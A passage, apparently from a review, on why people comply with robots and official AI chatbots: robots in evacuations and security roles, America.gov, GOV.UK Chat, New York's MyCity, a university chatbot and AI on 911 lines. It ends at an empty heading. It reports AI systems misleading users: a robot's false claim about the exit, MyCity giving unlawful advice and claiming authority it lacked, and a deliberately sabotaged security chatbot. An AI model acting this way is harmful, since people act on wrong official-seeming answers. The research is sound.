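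Claiming to know the closest exit doubled the share of participants who followed the robot, compared with the invitation alone, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In a second experiment, 42% followed the robot after almost the same message. A much longer explanation of how the robot knew the way did no better (39%) and slowed people down by about seven seconds. The short claim was false, because the two exits were equally far away, but participants could not check it before choosing. In this simulation, claiming specific knowledge was at least as effective as claiming an official role.

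Other people's behaviour also affected whether participants followed a robot. Wagner reports a related simulation in which 75% of participants followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit. The share fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, to 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and to less than 12% with both. Milgram's participants likewise rarely went to the maximum shock after seeing other teachers refuse. A labelled robot that persuades a person alone in a smoky hallway may have much less success in a crowded shopping centre.

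### Robots as security guards

In one field experiment, a robot playing a security guard stood in front of a main exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons and told people to use another exit about 30 metres away. Nobody had recruited these people or told them about the experiment. In the main version, the robot rose to its full height and opened its arms if someone kept approaching. Of 48 people, 29 (60%) took the other exit.

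A larger share of people obeyed a milder version, in which the robot held a sign saying that the exit was closed and repeated the instruction without moving its arms. In that version, 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 37 percentage points, with positive values favouring the milder version. The researchers removed the sign when they added the arm movements, so the sign may have helped or the gestures may have put people off. They also ran the milder version earlier in the day each time. In both versions, the detour was only 30 metres, so people had little reason to argue, and those who refused had to reach around a large robot to press the door button.

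*Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) describes a Kyoto University trial of a 120-centimetre humanoid robot dressed in a hat and a uniform modelled on a local security company's. The researchers hoped the uniform would bring some of the compliance that human guards get, citing research such as Bickman's. For 10 days in 2022, the robot directed families to the end of a queue for a train ride at a children's event. It also corrected people who stood in the wrong place or failed to move forward.

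The robot successfully directed 2,421 of the 2,486 people who joined the queue (97%). This is an imperfect measure of obedience because it leaves out anyone who walked away, and families who wanted to ride the train had to queue anyway. The robot's corrections are a better test. Visitors changed their behaviour in 52 of 54 cases, sometimes only after a second or third request. In the other two, they ignored the robot until a member of staff stepped in.

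Of 66 interviewed visitors who found the robot's directions good enough to follow, only four said this was because of its role, which they recognized from its uniform and appearance. One of them felt obliged to follow it because "he was dressed like a security guard". Far more (43) mentioned how well it did the job, such as its clear voice and gestures. The uniform may have influenced people without their realizing it, but the trial gives no way to check because every visitor met the robot in uniform.

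Visitors had other reasons to behave well. Some said they would obey the robot to set a good example for their children, and one said it would have annoyed her if she were single. Of 73 visitors whom the robot had not corrected, 43 thought a correction from a robot would be easier to accept than one from a human, often because a robot would not be angry or sarcastic. This differs from most of the laboratory experiments, in which people obeyed machines less than humans. However, these visitors only imagined being corrected, and the robot asked much less of people than the laboratory experiment that asked them to rename files for 80 minutes.

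Other robots in public places have had less success. Chang and colleagues cite one that asked people to keep a safe distance from one another, and people ignored it. The Kyoto robot may have done better because of its uniform, but the two robots also made different requests in different places.

### Whether a commanding manner helps

Wagner recommends that evacuation robots "be authoritative", with police-style lights, forceful gestures and commands. He has good reason to worry that people won't comply, since some were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. But there was no sign in the guard experiment that forceful gestures help, and in the Taiwanese video experiment people complied slightly more with the chatty museum robot than with the conventional one, even though they rated it as less authoritative.

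The results for each request suggest a simpler explanation than authority, which is that people may just have found the chatty robot better company. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that its conversation could have made it seem more like a peer. The largest gap was for listening to an advertisement, which 99% of people agreed to do for the chatty robot and 92% for the conventional one. For the other three requests, the gap was about three points or less. At least 97% of each group also agreed to donate 1,000 yen, which they probably wouldn't have done with their own money. The counts for individual requests imply slightly higher averages than the paper reports, but about the same difference between the robots.

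*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) describes the wider findings on robot authority as mixed. In one experiment, people complied more with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority. But Saunderson and Nejat found that a robot persuaded people more easily when it was their peer than when it had authority.

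### Repeats and recent trials

The Ghent experiment is the closest repeat of the dormitory experiment, but it used a different robot, building and food. The evacuation result is harder to confirm. Wagner says his group got mixed results when it tried to confirm findings from simulations with physical experiments. Nayyar and colleagues built robots to test their messages in a real office, but postponed the experiment because of COVID-19.

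Researchers have studied different questions in recent emergency trials. McClurg had 150 men play a school shooter in virtual reality, some of them against a robot that tried to get in their way. The most aggressive robot reduced the number of victims by 47% compared with no robot, by obstructing and distracting the shooter with a siren, lights and smoke, not by giving orders. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested 56 people in a virtual evacuation at the University of Bristol to find out how robots should move out of evacuees' way.

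## Government chatbots in public use

Several governments run chatbots that anyone can ask about taxes, benefits or passports. Journalists have tested some of the answers, and the UK's Government Digital Service has studied how much people trust its chatbot. Nobody appears to have measured how often people act on an official chatbot's answers.

### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. Visitors can type or speak a question without an account, and a chatbot answers in plain language with links to official pages. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, lists tasks the chatbot explains, including replacing a Social Security card, registering to vote and comparing Medicare plans. The National Design Studio, a White House design team, built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, operates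 it.

So far, the chatbot can only provide information. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order at the launch giving the government's budget office 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their services to the site. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, but excludes tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. From 2027, people should be able to apply for services such as Medicare and passports through the site. Errors could then do more harm, because the chatbot could misstate a rule and then help someone submit a form based on the mistake.

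The site is strongly branded as official. Its government web address includes the country's name, and it promises answers only from official sources. It also encourages people to give their "dates, state, and circumstances" to get better answers, which makes the service sound like personal advice. The chatbot declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. But when Scribner asked one of the site's own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, it said it could not give investment advice and then listed methods that families typically use, including the government's Trump Accounts. A parent could easily take that list as a recommendation.

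The site also assures visitors that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, so its accuracy depends partly on two outside companies, though the assurance may only mean that nobody can pay to change an answer. Scribner notes that the site does not prominently identify the models.

### Answers that contradicted the president

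On launch day, Associated Press reporters asked the chatbot about several of Trump's claims. According to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), it answered that official sources do not show widespread fraud changed the 2020 election, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent global warming is largely due to human emissions. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) found that it also contradicted Trump on farm bankruptcies, drug prices and the number of vaccinations for children.

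The chatbot then began refusing some of these questions. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) dates the change to the day after the launch, but the chatbot refused to answer Associated Press reporters while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes the next day.

| When | Subject of the question | Reply |
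|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | They had not fallen sharply since January 2025 |
| 29 September, during the launch event | The 2020 election | Refused as a "political question" |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused |
| 29 September, evening | Similar claims by Trump | Answered again |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020 | Refused for Lotz, though some of her colleagues were told that day that Biden had won |
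| 30 September, when Lotz's article appeared | Who won in 2020 | Biden |

The refusals were also selective. On 30 September, the chatbot declined to discuss election fraud but rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Its responses also changed with the wording of the question. A reporter in Florida got one response when he asked who won the election and a different one when he asked what federal sources say about who won.

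### Who changed the answers

The simplest explanation is that somebody in the government told the chatbot to avoid these subjects. Operators can do this by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each user's question. Legum's article treats the refusals as censorship by the administration. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the site's restrictions could be aligning its answers with what the president or his party wants, but that the changes could also be due to chance.

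David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered several innocent explanations. A question about an election result may be near the threshold of what the model treats as too political, so it sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently. The site may also store an answer for up to two hours and give it to other people.

Chance could plausibly explain why the chatbot answered a question, refused it and then answered it again. If it refused at random half the time, three attempts would produce that sequence one time in eight. If it also stored its answers, a single random refusal could reach everyone who asked the same question over the next two hours, which would look even more deliberate. A few screenshots therefore can't show whether anyone changed the settings.

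The developers seem to have written a special reply for at least one phrase. Stan reports that anyone who types "play Minecraft" gets a bureaucratic version of the video game's closing poem. This hidden joke shows that the developers can control particular replies, but it is not evidence that they did so for the election.

An outsider could detect when the chatbot's behaviour changed by asking the same question 100 times an hour, with small changes in wording to avoid stored answers. The 95% interval for each hour's refusal rate would be no wider than about ±10 percentage points, so a jump from 10% to 90% would be obvious. To find out who changed the behaviour and why, outsiders would need the GSA to publish the chatbot's instructions and a dated record of changes to them. The agency did not immediately respond when Axios, the news site Lotz writes for, asked about the restrictions. The White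 House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

Ordinary government web pages are easier to check than chatbot answers. For example, the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) shows when its publisher last updated it and links to a list of all updates. Everyone who opens the page at a given time sees the same text, and anyone can save a copy to compare with later versions. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so two people can receive different official answers to the same question without either of them knowing.

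### When a chatbot's answer sounds like the state's position

People may read an official chatbot's answer as a statement by the government. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, shared a screenshot of the chatbot's answer about Biden's victory with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". He was presumably joking, but the joke only works because the chatbot has the administration's name on it.

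The government's position isn't always clear, though, because the president, a statistics agency and an old report on a federal website may all contradict one another. The chatbot often handled this by describing what official records show, as in its answers on fraud and inflation. Such answers make the chatbot a theoretical authority at most, because it reports the records and does not decide anything for the government.

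A refusal can mislead without stating anything false. The chatbot told Lotz that it does not provide "political commentary, including election results". But the result of a presidential election is a matter of official record, and calling it commentary suggests that it is a matter of opinion. Someone who had seen the earlier answer might also think the government had withdrawn it.

The contradictions could have the opposite effect on people who distrust Trump. These people might conclude that a chatbot that contradicts the president must be honest, and then trust it about Medicare or vaccines. Its answers about the election are poor evidence of its accuracy on either subject.

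*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) covers the chatbot's answers to 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, found that it got some things right and others wrong. On the day the chatbot launched, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a summit that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He was talking about AI in general, but a patient who heard him might give more weight to a chatbot the government had just released.

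The chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Readers can check the links to see whether the chatbot misread a page, but this won't tell them whether the page itself is wrong.

These tests cannot show how often the chatbot is wrong, because reporters mostly chose questions whose answers they expected to embarrass the president, and few people visit a government website to ask those. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted in The Straits Times, reported that initial analyses found the answers generally evidence-based. Neither the reporters nor Gounder measured whether anyone acted on an answer.

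### GOV.UK Chat and the trusted brand

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's website GOV.UK, has published much more about how people respond to its chatbot. It first tested GOV.UK Chat with the public in late 2023. The system used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches GOV.UK for the pages most relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. The model can still misread a page, leave out a condition or add something that is not there, so its answer may differ from the official guidance.

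Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) states that some early users "underestimated or dismissed the inaccuracy risks" because of the credibility and duty of care they associated with GOV.UK. This is the most direct evidence from actual use that an official label affects how people see a chatbot. The mention of a duty of care suggests that users were judging more than the quality of the information. They may have assumed that the government would not offer a tool that could hurt them.

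GDS did not report how many users reacted this way. Everyone in the test also knew that the chatbot belonged to GOV.UK, and people using the same chatbot under an unfamiliar name might have been overconfident too, since many people misunderstand how language models work.

Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three false beliefs that users held:

- answers would be wrong only if the user asked the question badly;
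- answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK;
- users would be able to spot any mistakes.

Only the second belief depends on the brand. But that belief would also make the other two more dangerous, because someone who already trusts the source has less reason to look for mistakes.

GDS also tested different logos and found that GOV.UK's crown made users think the chatbot was trustworthy. It deliberately made the chatbot look different from the rest of GOV.UK by adding a cartoon-like avatar, animations and an emoji, and it described the chatbot as experimental. It also put links under each answer so that people could check the pages the chatbot had used. Users treated the presence of these links as a sign of credibility, so the links may have reassured some people who never opened them.

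### Whether the warnings worked

GDS found that a short warning on the start page was ineffective, as was a separate page shown before the chat began. It then moved the warnings into the conversation, in messages explaining that a language model can present false information confidently. The messages appeared one at a time to give people time to read each one, and users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

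After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. GDS reports that this was much higher than before, but it had asked the question slightly differently in earlier tests, so the new wording may account for some of the improvement. People who know that a chatbot can be wrong may still not check its answers.

GDS deliberately presented errors as a limitation of all generative AI, so that users would not think they were specific to GOV.UK Chat. The description is accurate and may stop people from concluding that the government has built an unusually bad product, but it gives them little help in deciding how much to rely on this chatbot. A figure such as "about one answer in ten is wrong or incomplete" would help more.

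Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council, commenting on the design article, asked why GOV.UK would use a tool that could undermine credibility it had spent years building. Kuba Bartwicki, GOV.UK's lead designer, replied that the chatbot could make answers easier to find and that its accuracy had steadily improved since 2023. People also reach wrong conclusions when they search through tens of thousands of pages, but GDS told another commenter that it had not directly compared the chatbot with search. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the chatbot leaves people better or worse informed than the website. In BIT's trial on simple questions, people with a chatbot did slightly worse and took longer.

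### Accuracy and use

The Government Digital Service ran two more pilots before releasing the chatbot. It reported the results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| Stage | People and questions | What users thought |
|---|---|---|
| First public test, late 2023 | About 1,000 people invited | Nearly 70% found it useful and just under 65% were satisfied (157 survey responses) |
| Web pilot | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions | GDS analysed 576 surveys but did not report separate ratings |
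| App pilot | 641 people, 2,670 questions in four weeks | 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied (45 survey responses) |
| Quiet release in the app, from 26 March to 14 May 2026 | More than 7,800 people, more than 15,000 questions | No ratings reported |

Accuracy rose from 76% in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest. Subject experts and automated tools judge the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says many inaccurate answers deal with only part of a question. That is often less serious than inventing a rule, but an answer that gives the right benefit deadline and omits an earlier one for self-employed people could harm a self-employed claimant as much as a wrong date would.

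The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of such questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), about 9% get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12% get none. GDS reports that performance after the quiet release matched the recent pilot. If all 15,000 questions were within scope, the chatbot would have given roughly 1,300 inaccurate or incomplete answers in seven weeks.

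Users' opinions of the chatbot hardly changed while its accuracy improved. Nearly 70% found it useful in 2023, compared with 73% in the app pilot, and satisfaction stayed at about 65%. Users may be unable to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so their ratings depend on other things, such as clarity and speed. The later version took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers. But the comparison is weak because the two tests involved different people and the 73% figure comes from only 45 responses, which gives a 95% interval of about ±13 points. Even so, GDS should not use satisfaction scores as a substitute for checking accuracy.

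The accuracy figures come from GDS, which built the chatbot. GDS also reports that the chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but doesn't give their scores. An outside audit that used real questions and published every answer would make these claims easier to assess. It could also report accuracy by subject, because someone claiming a benefit needs to know how accurate the chatbot is on benefits. An overall accuracy of 90% could mean 97% on driving licences and 75% on benefits.

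The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat official on 14 May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). People can use it only in the GOV.UK app, though GDS planned to start testing ways to add it to the website later in 2026. The latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models. New users see three messages, which explain the chatbot's purpose, encourage them to double-check answers and describe how GDS uses their conversations. GDS states that the chatbot does not attempt to give advice, but demand has been strongest for answers about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Many people who ask about these subjects are probably deciding what to do and may not notice any difference between information and advice.

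GDS has tested for deliberate misuse as well as mistakes. During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate or harmful replies, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. These safeguards matter because a screenshot of an offensive or false reply would carry the government's name. Automated monitoring of the live service also flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

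GDS's evidence on whether people acted on the chatbot's answers comes from what users told it. Pilot participants said the answers helped them decide what to do next, and some said the chatbot had saved them a phone call. The pilot reports don't give figures for how many people opened the links to check an answer, or how many followed a wrong answer.

GDS could probably measure some of this with data it already collects. Its assessors rate samples of answers, and the service could record whether the recipient of each one opened a link. If people opened links for 20% of accurate answers and 20% of inaccurate ones, that would suggest they could not tell which answers needed checking. GDS could also ask users two weeks later what they had done and compare their replies with the ratings, which would give a rough rate of over-compliance (following wrong answers) and under-compliance (ignoring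 right ones).

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot gave wrong legal advice on an official city website. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched the chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI technology, in October 2023 to help business owners. It was labeled a trial version and carried a warning that it could sometimes produce incorrect, harmful or biased content.

In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that covers technology, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong in New York. Ten Markup staff members separately asked about housing vouchers and all got the same wrong answer, so a landlord who asked twice to check would have become more confident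 in it.

The chatbot also told a reporter that people could use it for professional business advice. It was claiming more authority than the city had delegated, since the city had set it up to provide information and had warned that it made mistakes. A user who had skipped the warning might reasonably have believed this claim.

After the report, the city strengthened its warning, telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, but kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money. The reporters had tested the chatbot's answers but did not check whether business owners acted on them. A landlord who followed its advice and turned away a tenant could have broken the law, and the tenant would have lost a home without ever using the chatbot.

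### Singapore's gov.sg chatbot

Singapore's government was testing a new chatbot in August 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). GovTech Singapore (the government's technology agency) and the Public Service Division said that the chatbot does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public.

This statement limits the chatbot's role and points people to someone else who can help. It is useful to people who already doubt an answer or have an unusual case. It does less for people who get a clear, confident and wrong answer, because they see no reason to call a helpline. There is little evidence yet about the chatbot's errors or whether people act on its answers, because it is so new. During the test, the government could measure how often people call a helpline after using the chatbot, and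 whether those who got wrong answers are more likely to call than those who got right ones.

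## AI systems provided by employers, universities and emergency services

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat only under that name, so its pilots could not show how much the name affected users' responses. A German university's branded chatbot allowed a closer comparison because it ran on the same model as ChatGPT, which its users could also use. People who used both trusted the university's version more. Employees may find it harder to question an institution's AI because they can be punished for ignoring it, and emergency callers because they may have no time to check it.

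### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

Hannig and colleagues surveyed the university's students and staff from 3 March to 12 May 2025. The university had launched its chatbot at the end of 2024, and 5,593 people were using it by the time the survey closed. The chatbot used GPT-4o by default, the OpenAI model that also ran ChatGPT at the time, but users could switch to other models. The university had built a page with its own name, logo and colours, and given every model the same one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant. It had not trained or adapted any of the models.

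Of the 526 participants, 116 used both systems at least once a month. They rated each system on the same statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT | Effect size d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 (0.52 to 0.93) |
| False statements noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 (−0.92 to −0.52) |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 (−1.39 to −0.92) |
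| Caution about false statements | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.30) |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 (could be chance) |

The effect size, d, is the average difference between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences were normally distributed, d = 0.73 would mean that about 77% of users trusted the university's version more. Usefulness ratings were not reliably higher for that version.

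People reported being about equally careful with both systems, but this is weak evidence. Both averages were near the top of the scale, and answers to the three questions about caution were only loosely related, so the questions may not measure a single habit. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone checked an answer.

Hannig and colleagues had expected the university's advantage to be larger among people who trusted the university more, as the idea of trust transfer predicts. They found no reliable sign of this (p = 0.44). Each extra point of trust in the university was associated with about 0.34 points more trust in its chatbot, but also with 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT. The university has nothing to do with ChatGPT, so some people may be more trusting in general.

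The study does not rule out trust transfer, though. The gap between the two systems grew by an estimated 0.07 points for each extra point of trust in the university, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.23. At the top of that range, the gap would be 0.46 points wider for someone who trusted the university two points more, an increase almost as large as the average gap.

### Other differences between the two chatbots

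The two systems differed in more than their names:

- ChatGPT showed a permanent reminder under the text box that it can make mistakes, while the university showed a warning only on the login page.
- The university set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.
- The university kept chats out of model training and processed data within the EU.
- ChatGPT offered voice input, web search and file uploads, which the university's chatbot lacked.
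- People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for study and work, and ChatGPT for private purposes too.

Users had good reason to worry less about privacy with the university's chatbot, because it protected their data better, but many may not have known this. In a five-question test about the chatbot, 46% of those who used both systems got at least four questions right and 15% got none right. People who knew little about the chatbot could have been relying on the university's name, although the differences between the two systems did not depend reliably on test scores.

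The missing reminder could explain why people noticed fewer false statements in the university's chatbot, but so could differences in how they used the two chatbots. About 67% used ChatGPT to search for information, compared with 53% for the university's version, and a chatbot has more chances to state something false when it answers a factual question than when it polishes a paragraph. Some people had probably also used ChatGPT for years and remembered its older models' mistakes, whereas the university's chatbot was only a few months old.

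To find out whether the university's chatbot really made fewer mistakes than ChatGPT, Hannig and colleagues gave both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. They also tested how well the systems recognized false statements, using 10,000 examples from the HaluEval benchmark. The university's chatbot was right on 71.9% of these and ChatGPT on 70.1%.

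The researchers suggest that people noticed fewer mistakes in a system that may have made more. The TruthfulQA gap is 12 percentage points, but treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% interval from about −7 to 31 points, so chance could explain the gap. The test suggests that the lower temperature did not greatly reduce errors. It cannot show which system made more mistakes in ordinary use, because few students ask questions designed to draw out false answers.

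The sample is also a problem because the researchers recruited people partly through the chatbot's own start page, so they probably reached many who liked it. They always asked about the university's chatbot before ChatGPT. When they compared 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT, the differences in privacy concerns and noticed errors remained, but the difference in trust was no longer reliable. Groups of that size would very probably have revealed a trust gap as large as the one among people who used both. People may exaggerate a difference when they rate two systems side by side, or some may use only ChatGPT because they already trust it.

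The university could test the effect of its name directly by hiding its name and logo from a random half of users. If 4,600 users then answered the same questions about trust, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Following an AI system at work

The German survey was anonymous and people could use either system, so fear of losing a job or being penalized for preferring ChatGPT is unlikely to explain their trust. Ruling out that fear matters because university staff made up a larger share of the people who used both systems than of the full sample.

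An employee might follow a company's assistant without believing it. Suppose an assistant tells a clerk to reject a colleague's expense claim, and the clerk thinks there is a 60% chance that it has misread the rules. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can blame the company's own tool, so the mistake costs her little, say 1 unit. If she overrules it and it is right, she has ignored the company's instructions, which costs her 5. Her expected costs are

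following: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

overruling: 0.4 × 5 = 2.

She does better by following advice she thinks is probably wrong. With these costs, she would overrule the assistant only if she were more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure it was wrong.

The managerial AI described in *From Tool to Agent* could create this kind of imbalance, so a company's AI might get more compliance than the AI supervisors did in the experiments by Lanz and colleagues.

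An employer could test whether staff follow an AI assistant because they fear a penalty or because they believe its advice. It could let managers see refusals for only a random half of staff, and ask everyone how likely they think an answer is to be right before they act on it. Suppose 80% followed the assistant when a manager could see refusals and 55% when nobody could. If both groups thought the answers equally likely to be right, the difference of 25 percentage points would be due to fear of a penalty rather than belief in the advice. When Bickman ran a similar test in the street, it made no difference whether the guard could see people, but the pedestrians did not work for the guard, so the result may not apply to employees.

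People may also comply because they have no better source of advice. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to imagine that a company had hired them to work from home and sent them a laptop and a cybersecurity chatbot. The participants used the chatbot to set up passwords, a firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and the automatic screen lock on a real Windows system. After three of the five tasks, the researchers secretly switched the chatbot to a model they had trained to give harmful advice. For example, it recommended passwords of three or four characters and advised people to turn off the screen lock.

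Participants completed 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks by following the bad advice. The exact rate is uncertain because the paper also reports that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make 20 tasks. Participants distrusted the sabotaged chatbot in 17 of the 28 tasks where the researchers recorded a judgment, but some still did what it told them. One participant with no experience of firewalls followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness".

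The company in the story seems to have influenced at least two participants, in opposite ways. One wrote, "I trust it because I was told to use it," despite also thinking the advice was wrong. Another distinguished the employer's authority from the chatbot's, and would have encrypted the disk only if the employer had directly said to. This participant did not expect a chatbot to represent the employer's security policies accurately.

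Some participants also treated accurate directions as a sign of good advice. One rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after it correctly explained where to find the screen-lock setting, even though it had told them to turn the lock off. The chatbot was right about something they could see on the screen, which gave them some reason to think it knew about security too. Prior knowledge helped participants spot bad advice, and most recognized that they shouldn't turn off the screen lock.

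The experiment can only illustrate these reactions. It had 15 participants and no comparison with a chatbot that did not belong to a company, so it cannot show how the company's name affected their reactions. The instructions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, which they could not check online, and they faced no penalty for refusing. Some may have complied because they wanted to finish the task for the researchers.

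### AI on emergency and non-emergency phone lines

Emergency services use AI mostly on their non-emergency lines, which people call about problems such as noise or parking. New Orleans also uses it on 911, the US emergency number, in one situation. Since autumn 2023, an AI system has answered when every human call-taker is busy and someone calls from within 200 metres of a car crash that the city's 911 centre already knows about. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the centre, describes this in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026).

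The system tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about that crash. Anyone who gives an answer other than "yes", in any language, goes back to the queue for a human. The system tells anyone who answers "yes" that 911 knows about the crash, asks them to stay on the line if they were in it or have more information, and says that otherwise they may hang up.

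This message does not strongly direct callers, but it carries the authority of 911. Someone who saw a passenger thrown into a ditch might hang up, assuming that the ambulance crew already knew. Callers have to decide whether they have new information without knowing what others have reported. OPCD says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the system, but its account gives no error rate.

Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, warns that AI on emergency lines may fail to understand people with strong accents. The New Orleans design limits this risk because callers the system does not understand should be transferred to a human. It would be more dangerous for the system to mistakenly hear "yes" from someone calling about a shooting on the same corner. That caller would still hear the invitation to stay on the line, but might be too frightened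 to take it in.

The Shreveport Times first reported that AI would answer New Orleans' 911 calls instead of humans. According to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), national outlets repeated the story and worried residents contacted council members and the mayor's office. The newspaper later corrected the story. The service it described did not exist, but the residents' reaction suggests that 911's name is not enough to make people comfortable with an AI. A false story like this could also lead to under-compliance if people hung up on the real system or hesitated to call.

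Karl Fasold, OPCD's executive director, told Axios that the district would not hesitate to use AI on the non-emergency side, because "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". He said a mistake on 911 could kill someone. The stakes do usually differ, but people sometimes call the non-emergency line about an emergency. For example, a caller reporting a noisy neighbour may be hearing an assault without realising it.

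Other systems have safeguards for urgent calls. TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers* describes a system from Aurelian that introduces itself as an automated assistant, asks why the person is calling, and transfers anything that sounds like an emergency to a human. The City of Phoenix says callers to its police non-emergency line can always ask for a live dispatcher. Fairfax County, Virginia (2025) limited its trial to calls that did not need police, firefighters or medical help. These safeguards still depend on the system or the caller recognizing that the call is urgent.

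Some services give the AI a human name. Boulder's police call theirs "Ashley", according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026), and Lake County, Indiana, calls its system "AVA". Unless the system also introduces itself as automated, callers might think they are speaking to a dispatcher and that a trained person has judged their call non-urgent.

Some of these systems can end a call as well as give information. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, a document from the US national 911 programme, describes one in Arlington County. After a severe windstorm, the county's non-emergency line was flooded with calls about fallen trees, power cuts and broken traffic lights. The system asked callers why they were calling and compared their answers with a list of phrases for each type of problem. It could then direct them to a web page for reporting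 storm damage and end the call without a call-taker hearing it.

Emergency services' AI systems already handle many calls. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that AVA, the center's AI system, took more than 35,000 calls within months. In San Diego County, a chatbot launched in March 2026 soon diverted nearly 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers, according to Government Technology's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Both figures measure the reduction in dispatchers' work, so a wrongly diverted call still counts as a success.

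Even a low error rate could matter on a busy line. Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling* describes an AI voice assistant on an Ontario line that receives about 300,000 calls a year. If it diverted 20% of them and one diverted call in 1,000 was a real emergency, it would wrongly divert

300,000 × 0.20 × 0.001 = 60 emergencies a year.

An audit could easily miss emergencies among the diverted calls. If reviewers listened to 1,000 of these calls and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% interval), or 180 calls a year.

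AI used on emergency calls could make more errors for some groups of callers than for others. A technology officer in Seattle's government warned the Fire Department years ago that experimenting with AI on 911 medical calls would pose equity risks, according to the Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*.

Human call-takers make serious mistakes too. *911 Officials Pledge Transparency, Then Walk Out* (Jannene, 2026) reports that two call-takers in Milwaukee failed to trigger an immediate response to the beating of a 99-year-old woman, despite increasingly clear evidence. A fair test of an AI system would compare its missed emergencies with those of human call-takers and include the harm caused by waiting. In New Orleans, the AI answers only when every call-taker is busy, so the callers it speaks to would otherwise be waiting in a queue.

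### A wildfire chatbot

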